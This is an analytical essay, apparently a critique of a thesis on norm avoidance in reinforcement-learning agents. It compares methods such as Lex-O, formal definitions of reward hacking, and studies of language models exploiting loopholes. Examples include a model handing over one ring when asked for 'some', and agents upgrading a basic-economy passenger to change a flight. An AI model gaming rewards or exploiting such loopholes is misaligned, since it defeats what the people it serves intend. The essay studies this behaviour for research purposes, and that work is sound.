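The environments are deterministic, and Alcaraz reports one trajectory for each method and case. This is reasonable when there are so few states that the estimates can settle at exact values, but in larger environments, separate training runs can give different results. After searching for penalties in Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues trained new policies instead of reporting the best results from the search, which would have been biased upwards. A larger test of Lex-O would need similar care.

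Alcaraz notes that researchers working on normative systems often make environments for a single paper and do not share them, and calls for a public benchmark with grids, text scenarios and continuous environments. Researchers would then not have to write the tests for their own methods.

### The designer's list of objectives

Cases 3 and 4 have the same answers to the first two questions and differ only on the third. In both, the household can take less than its optimal amount from the pool and then buy from the grid, so an electricity meter in the house could show identical readings. This behaviour is wrong in Case 3 but correct in Case 4, because helping the neighbours is one of the objectives in Case 4.

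If a designer forgets to list "help the neighbours" as an objective, a household that shares out of consideration and then buys would count as avoiding the norm. Conversely, if the designer of Case 3 adds "leave some energy in the pool", taking less now achieves a listed objective. The purchase that follows is then excused, although the household's reason for taking less may not have changed.

Alcaraz suggests that a program might one day write the list of objectives, but this would make the list harder to control. Methods for discovering sub-goals look for intermediate states that are useful for later success. For a household that profits from buying, "has taken less than the optimal amount" is such a state. If the algorithm listed it as an objective, that objective would serve as the excuse for the loophole.

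Cases 5 and 6 depend less on the list. If serving the crowd is made an objective, waiting becomes correct, but speeding is still wrong because the tram can shorten the next stop. Case 4 is therefore the only case in which a second objective excuses non-compliance. It is also the only one in which Lex-O and Lex-C behave differently, so the exemption has been tested on only one example, whose correct answer is open to dispute.

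### Options that the benchmark leaves out

To keep the environments compact, Alcaraz omits options that are strictly worse than others. The household in Case 3 cannot take less from the pool and then buy nothing, and the tram in Case 5 cannot wait and then obey the limit. No ideal agent would choose either option, but including them would change the agent's estimates, because Q_C† assumes that the agent will comply as fully as possible later on.

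Suppose the household in Case 3 can stop after taking less. Taking less then has a Q_C† of 0, because the household could stop, and the best available Q_G, because it could buy. Lex-O requires only these two values and a Q_V of 0 for an exemption. The household therefore takes less, receives the exemption and buys, which is the behaviour that Case 3 is meant to rule out.

It does this without having a second objective. By the same reasoning, deleting "help the neighbours" from the list in Case 4 would not stop Lex-O from buying. Lex-O treats the two published cases differently because the household can stop after taking less in Case 4 but not in Case 3. The second objective, which is supposed to justify the purchase, does not affect whether the household gets the exemption.

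The tram from the earlier examples, with its four plans, has the same problem. The returns are the illustrative ones used before:

| Method | If waiting always leads to speeding | If a tram that waited can also obey the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lex | Leaves on time and obeys the limit (10) | Waits, then obeys the limit (4) |
| Lex-C | Leaves on time and obeys the limit (10) | Waits, then obeys the limit (4) |
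| Lex-O | Leaves on time and obeys the limit (10) | Waits, then speeds (14) |

Lex fails because, as explained earlier, its reward estimate for waiting includes speeding that it will later forbid. Lex-C fails in the same way, because waiting and leaving also tie on its extra filters. Lex-O, which has the best score on the benchmark, is the only one of the three methods that avoids the norm here. It has granted an exemption for waiting, so the tram speeds.

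Lex-O goes wrong because it checks separately whether the agent can reach the objective and whether the agent can comply, instead of checking whether the agent can do both on the same route. The function Q_GC, introduced above for finding compliant routes, provides this check. If Lex-O granted the exemption only when Q_GC showed a compliant route to the objective, sharing would still qualify, because helping the neighbours breaks no norm, but taking less in order to buy would no longer qualify.

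Another gap is that once the agent has earned an exemption, C‡ is 0 at later steps for every norm, even if the exempted action defeated none. Suppose the household's first task is to charge a car, which neither breaks nor defeats a norm. Charging is the best action for that objective and leaves compliance possible, so it earns an exemption. The household can then take less from the pool and buy while C‡ stays at 0, even in the original version of Case 3. A designer could prevent this by recording exemptions separately for each norm and granting them only for the action that defeats that norm.

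### A car that keeps turning back

Lex-C and Lex-O can also fail when an agent can retrace its steps, which no agent does in the six cases. One example is Case 2 with a short stretch of road added between the junction and the obstacle. From the junction, the car can reach its destination in 3 steps by driving up to the obstacle and over the pavement, or in 10 steps by the detour. The car earns 100 points for arriving and loses 1 for each step.

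| Action at the junction | Q_G | Q_C | Q_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive towards the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 97 |
| Take the detour | 1 | 0 | 90 |

At the junction, driving towards the obstacle has a Q_C of 0 because the car can still turn back and take the detour. This action therefore ties with taking the detour until the reward filter, which selects driving towards the obstacle. Once the car reaches the obstacle, driving onto the pavement has a Q_C of −1, so the car turns round. The estimates at the junction have not changed, so it drives towards the obstacle again. Unless the state records how much time is left, the car goes back and forth until the episode ends.

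The reward estimate of 97 assumes that the car will use the pavement, which a higher filter forbids. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, explain why agents should not learn their Q-functions independently in this way. If each function assumes that the agent will act as well as possible for one objective, the resulting actions can be poor for the others. Existing algorithms instead take the maximum in each update only over actions acceptable for the more important objectives. Under this rule, driving towards the obstacle would be worth 88, since the car would need one step to get there, one to return and ten for the detour. The detour is worth 90, so the car would take it at once.

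This change would also make the tram leave on time under Lex and Lex-C. It would not fix Lex-O's exemption for the household that takes less in order to buy, because that exemption makes the purchase acceptable.

### When outcomes depend on chance

All three methods give absolute priority to avoiding violations, so when outcomes depend on chance, they could produce an agent like Neufeld and colleagues' car, which never leaves the garage. Alcaraz mentions Cliff Walking, a standard exercise in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. If the agent can slip, it may do better to take a longer path away from the edge. For designers who can accept some risk, Alcaraz suggests the tolerance margin described earlier, which keeps actions slightly worse than the best one as well as the best one itself.

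Tercan and Prabhu distinguish this kind of margin, which they call slack, from a fixed threshold. A traveller who wants to arrive within 30 minutes sets a threshold, while one who accepts a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest sets a slack. They report that earlier researchers proved convergence for one method with slack, but only for slack values generally too small to express what a user wants.

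A small margin at each step can add up to a large loss. Suppose the tram passes ten junctions and, at each one, may choose an action whose chance of reaching the goal is up to 0.05 below the best available. If it uses the whole margin every time, its chance of reaching the goal can fall from 1 to 0.5, even though it never exceeds the margin at any junction.

An ordinary Q-learning agent can ignore how it reached a state, because only future rewards matter. Thresholds create a problem because the best action may then depend on how much the agent has already earned towards the threshold. A tram that needs 20 passengers and already has 19 should act differently from one that has 5, even at the same stop. Tercan and Prabhu find that Q-learning with thresholds performs very poorly in most cases for this reason, and that agents sometimes fail to reach the goal. They demonstrate such failures in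 several settings, including problems where reaching a goal is the main objective and the quality of the route is secondary. Lex-C similarly ranks its filters for goals above those for compliance, so adding tolerance to it could easily cause new failures.

Their alternative adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-functions. At each update, it improves the most important objective still below its threshold, while trying not to worsen the objectives above it in importance. They tested this on problems where thresholded Q-learning had failed. Nobody has yet combined it with Alcaraz's signals, and doing so would be difficult because C† and C‡ are computed from Q-functions.

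### Do the methods eliminate norm avoidance?

In the thesis summary, Alcaraz writes that the strategies "eliminated norm avoidance without completely sacrificing efficiency". Alcaraz is more cautious in the chapter on future work, writing of norm avoidance that there is currently "no method that ensures its absence" and that the architecture has no formal guarantees.

The first statement is too strong even for the six cases, because Lex drives on the pavement when there is a detour. The statement is accurate for Lex-C and Lex-O in those cases, but the household that can change its mind is a counterexample for Lex-O. The efficiency claim is hard to assess because the results list the agents' paths but not their rewards.

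The benchmark also leaves out the example of the taxi that waits for the evening, when an exception to a norm applies. That example has a larger grid, several norms and room to drive back and forth, so it would test some features the six benchmark cases lack. If Lex-C delivered the passenger without waiting for the exception, that would be stronger evidence in its favor than its five correct answers on the benchmark.

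## Is norm avoidance a separate problem from reward hacking, and does the definition capture it?

Reinforcement learning agents often exploit flaws in what their designers reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Alcaraz treats norm avoidance and reward hacking as separate phenomena that can occur alone or together, although the taxi that idles until the evening looks much like an example of reward hacking.

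### When is a reward function hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They distinguish the true reward, which reflects everything the designer wants, from a proxy, an imperfect substitute that the designer uses for training. J(π) stands for the expected return of policy π. For a given set of policies, the two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies π and π' such that

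J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π') and J_true(π) > J_true(π')

The definition requires only that some possible change of policy would raise the proxy return and lower the true return, whether or not any agent makes that change.

In their example, a robot cleans a house in which the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen matter equally. If the robot earns a reward only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. If it earns a reward for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is unhackable.

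Such pairs are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues call this definition too restrictive. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and count it as hackable if the best policy for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes Laidlaw and colleagues' definition as less strict.

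### The tram as a reward hacker

Applying these definitions to the tram requires writing the purpose of the speed limit into the true reward. The limit protects people near the track, so suppose that the danger from speeding reduces the true reward by 5, whatever the tram's reason for speeding. This true reward needs no exception for lateness, because a tram delayed by a lorry should still speed if arriving on schedule is worth more than 5. The proxy is the usual return minus a penalty of 5 for each violation. The last column shows the true return if the danger reduces the true reward by only 3.

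| Plan | Proxy | True return, danger costs 5 | True return, danger costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave on time, obey the limit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Leave on time, speed | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Wait for more passengers, then speed | 14 | 9 | 11 |
| Wait for more passengers, then obey the limit | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the true reward subtracts 5 for the danger, the pair is hackable, because switching from the plan worth 10 to waiting and then speeding raises the proxy return to 14 and lowers the true return to 9. The tram's norm avoidance is then a case of reward hacking.

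Skalse and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. They consider earlier researchers' distinction between tampering and other ways of gaming a reward imprecise, because a reward function could prohibit tampering as long as the state records its effects.

Alcaraz separates norm avoidance from reward hacking because the agent does accomplish its task, though not in the way the designer expected. Accomplishing the task does not rule out reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it, because their definition does not refer to tasks. For example, a tram that arrives on schedule can still have a lower true return than it could have had.

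A better argument supports Alcaraz's conclusion. If the penalty for the danger is 3, the proxy and the true reward rank the four plans in the same order, so the pair is unhackable for this set of plans. Waiting and then speeding is then the best plan under both rewards. But Definition 20, the thesis's definition of norm avoidance, still classifies the speeding as norm avoidant because it does not take into account how much harm the speeding does. Reward hacking can also occur without norm avoidance. In an example mentioned by Skalse and colleagues, a boat in a racing game circles to collect bonus items instead of following the course, which involves no norm or exception.

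The case where the danger penalty is 3 also shows how strict their definition becomes when policies can be random. A tram that waits and then speeds half the time has a proxy return of 9 and a true return of 7.5. One that leaves on time and speeds has a proxy return of 7 and a true return of 9. The two reward functions are therefore a hackable pair after all, even though the same plan is best for both.

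Laidlaw and colleagues' version avoids this, but it depends on the reference policy. If the reference is a driver who leaves on time and obeys the limit, the tram hacks its reward when the penalty for danger is 5 but not when it is 3. If the reference is a driver who picks one of the four plans at random, the average true return is only 7.5 or 8.5, and the tram does not hack its reward in either case.

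Definition 20 is still useful because designers rarely know the true reward. If they could quantify the danger, they could train the tram on it and would not need the norm. Without that figure, a program can still check whether a norm is defeated, whether the agent complied and whether there was another route. The definition also identifies which step was wrong, whereas hackability is a property of two reward functions and does not apply to single transitions.

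### Following a rule against its spirit

An agent can also defeat the purpose of a norm while obeying it. Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023) that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm. Alcaraz describes their examples as situations where an agent follows a norm in the way that best serves its reward or goal, and as a result inconveniences or harms people.

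Suppose a tram passes a crowded platform at exactly the speed limit and drenches everyone with puddle water. The limit applies, no exception has defeated it, and the tram complies. C, D and V are all 0, as they would be for a considerate driver. Definition 20 covers only non-compliance with a defeated norm, so it does not apply.

Alcaraz deliberately excludes such cases, arguing that an agent that avoids a norm takes particular actions to escape it, while the agents Arnold and Scheutz describe pursue their reward without accounting for side effects. This difference might not matter to the people on the platform. A designer could add a norm about puddles, but would then need others for gravel, noise and dazzling headlights. Arnold and Scheutz conclude that learning the spirit of a norm requires common-sense inference as well as data, and that reinforcement learning alone is inadequate for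 robots that deal with people in real time.

### Loopholes in instructions to language models

Language models have some of this common sense, but they can use it to find loopholes. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to comply with the user but keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible. The user then asked for "some" of them. Giving away one ring satisfies the request literally, but someone who asks for "some rings" almost certainly wants more than one.

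Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, gave away only one object in 318 of 480 trials. It did so even when it had 10,000. In a separate multiple-choice test, it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one, so it had not simply misread the request. Several other models usually gave away more than one. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

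Definition 20 does not apply to these trials either, because the request has no exception. The loophole is in what counts as "some", which is for constitutive norms to define. Giving away one ring complies with the request unless the designer adds a norm that "some" means at least two, which would make it a plain violation.

An airline's rules come much closer to the cases Alcaraz had in mind. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audits τ²-bench, a benchmark in which language models act as customer service agents and must follow a written policy. The benchmark's airline policy forbids modifying basic economy flights, but it lets every passenger change cabin and lets passengers in other cabins change flights. An agent can therefore upgrade a basic economy passenger and then change the flight.

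Cao analysed 1,968 runs by three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. Seven of the airline tasks depended on a gap or ambiguity in the policy. The models succeeded in 37% of attempts at these seven tasks and 51% of attempts at the other airline tasks. Two of the seven involved upgrading and then changing the flight. The models passed one of these in 1 of 12 attempts and the other in 6 of 12. Cao does not blame the models, because the policy can be read in more than one way and the benchmark accepts only one reading. When the maintainers revised the benchmark, they allowed the upgrade route in one of these two tasks and ruled it out in the other, without changing the policy.

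Whether Definition 20 can settle the matter depends on how someone translates the policy into norms:

- A general ban on changing flights, with a permission for passengers outside basic economy. The upgrade then creates an exception, and the agent is responsible for it. In the restated version of the definition, changing the flight is norm avoidance unless the upgrade served another listed goal, such as a passenger's wish for a better seat, and there was no way to change the flight without creating the exception.
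- A ban that applies only to basic economy. The upgrade then makes the ban's condition false, so the norm is no longer activated. Nothing has defeated it, and Definition 20 does not apply.

The policy's wording fits the second translation better, so the definition would probably miss the clearest real example of the behaviour it describes. Treating a norm the agent has switched off like one it has defeated would not be a good fix, because a car that leaves the road and stops in a car park also switches off the ban on stopping on the road, which is what the ban is meant to encourage.

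### Should designers write better norms?

One could object that all these agents merely expose bad drafting, and there is some evidence that better drafting helps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also found the airline workaround, as The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds*. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated its intent to prevent every path to a modification. Cao similarly recommends adding one clarifying sentence to the policy rather than correcting tasks one by one.

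This remedy works only for agents that can read. A Q-learning taxi receives numbers, so explaining the purpose of the speed limit to it has no effect. Someone would have to turn that purpose into a condition the program can check. Definition 20 is an attempt to do this.

Designers can also use software to close gaps in a policy. Cao found two ambiguities in the retail policy, but neither affected any task because the ordering system blocked the actions in question. The system could do this because each retail procedure depended on a single status, such as "pending". The airline's rules depend on one another in more complicated ways, and its system leaves some checks to the agent.

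Larger experiments suggest that patching loopholes may never finish the job. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, they took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then trained a language model as follows:

1. The model reads the rules and the scoring system and proposes strategies. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes.
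2. A second language model works out the consequences of each strategy and scores them.
3. Each successful exploit becomes a new rule that forbids it, and strategies that break this rule earn nothing in later rounds.

The trained model rediscovered loopholes corresponding to 61.25% of the removed amendments. When Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the systems, the model kept finding more. Its later strategies often used the same mechanism as earlier ones but fitted the wording of the new rules. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first discovery but hardly changed how many loopholes the model eventually found.

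The study is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning causes the problem. With the same number of attempts, the untrained model found 53.75% of the historical loopholes, and in a set of invented worlds it found more than the trained model did (60.60% against 52.10%). The simulations also simplify how institutions work, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

Applying Definition 20 to these simulations would take a lot of preparation, because the rules are ordinary text and the scoring does not separate goals from other rewards. In one, a traveller earns 50 points for arriving and one point for each dollar saved. Someone would have to decide that arriving is a goal and saving money is not, list the exceptions, and find out which transitions are possible.

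The exercise would still be worthwhile because it would separate loopholes from concealed violations. In the airline ticket simulation, the model generated advice to buy a ticket to a more distant city and get off at the stopover, without linking a frequent flyer account to the booking. The airline can suspend those accounts if a traveller breaks its contract, so leaving them unlinked helps the traveller escape the penalty. If the contract forbids skipping a flight, skipping one is a violation even if the traveller hides it.

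### Are exceptions there to be used?

Another objection is that an agent using an exception does only what the rules allow. The people who adopted dogs during the lockdowns, for example, broke no law by walking them. But Alcaraz holds artificial agents to a higher standard because they have no rights.

That reply is incomplete, because many agents act on behalf of people who do have rights. If an airline's rules entitle a passenger to upgrade and then change flights, an assistant working for the passenger arguably ought to mention it, while one working for the airline has less reason to. The household's energy program likewise exercises the household's permission to buy from the grid. Whether the agent should behave ideally therefore depends partly on whom it serves, and Definition 20 reflects this only through the designer's list of goals.

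Even if we ignore the dog owners' rights, the definition has trouble distinguishing their motives. Suppose one person adopts a dog for company and another only to be allowed outside, and both take the same steps. The definition can excuse both if "have a dog" is on the list of goals, but otherwise it excuses neither.

### What about the agent's reasons?

The two adopters seem to differ in their intentions. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that even for ordinary violations, detecting what happened is not enough. In one of their examples, a driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner. In another, it speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency. The fine should stand only in the first case.

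They divide intentional violations into four types, each with its own response:

| Type | Response |
|---|---|
| Direct violation, for the agent's own benefit | Sanction |
| Justified exception | No sanction |
| Civil disobedience, meant to change the norm | Sanction, but record it as a reason to reform the norm |
| Trolling, done to attract attention or punishment | Sanction, and ignore it when reforming the norm |

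Norm avoidance is none of these, because it involves no violation. But a supervising program could still record it as a reason for reform. If trams keep arriving late at a stop where nothing delays them, the operator should examine the exception as well as the trams.

Sorting cases by intention requires agents that can give reasons, which a tram trained by Q-learning cannot do. Definition 20 avoids this difficulty because it does not refer to intent.

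Language models do produce reasons, and the models that Choi and colleagues tested sometimes wrote out both readings of an instruction before choosing the more profitable one. They warn, however, that such text may not accurately describe what caused the behaviour, and they take no position on whether the models have beliefs about intentions. If a test relied on a model's stated reasons, an agent could therefore be excused merely for describing its conduct well. Asking what the agent would have done without the exception, as suggested earlier for the tram, is safer because it depends on behaviour.

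### Would learning from people solve the problem?

Some agents learn norms from demonstrations of good behaviour instead of written rules. Alcaraz suggests that these agents should not avoid norms if their demonstrators do not. This is plausible for an agent that simply copies what people did in each situation. If the drivers in the demonstrations always leave ordinary stops on time, the tram will too.

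Other agents use inverse reinforcement learning, inferring a reward function from the demonstrations and then training on it. Drivers who never wait at ordinary stops might dislike waiting, might not care about extra fares, or might respect the purpose of the speed limit. These explanations fit the same data but lead to different behaviour at the busy stop, where the tram ought to wait. An agent that inferred a dislike of waiting would leave the crowd behind.

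An inferred reward is also a proxy, so an agent can hack it. Skalse and colleagues suggest that such rewards are perhaps best used to assist learning, not as specifications to optimise. They add that their strict definition weakens this conclusion.

Another disadvantage of learning only from examples is that the agent has no explicit norms. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* points out that such an agent can represent choices of action but not conflicts between norms, so it cannot genuinely explain why it acted as it did. An operator who wanted to know whether a tram trained this way had avoided the speed limit would still have to write the norm down.

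The demonstrations also need checking, because people avoid norms too. If some of the recorded drivers had learned to linger at stops and then speed, the tram would copy them, even though the recordings would contain no violations. Somebody would need a definition of norm avoidance to remove those trips from the data.
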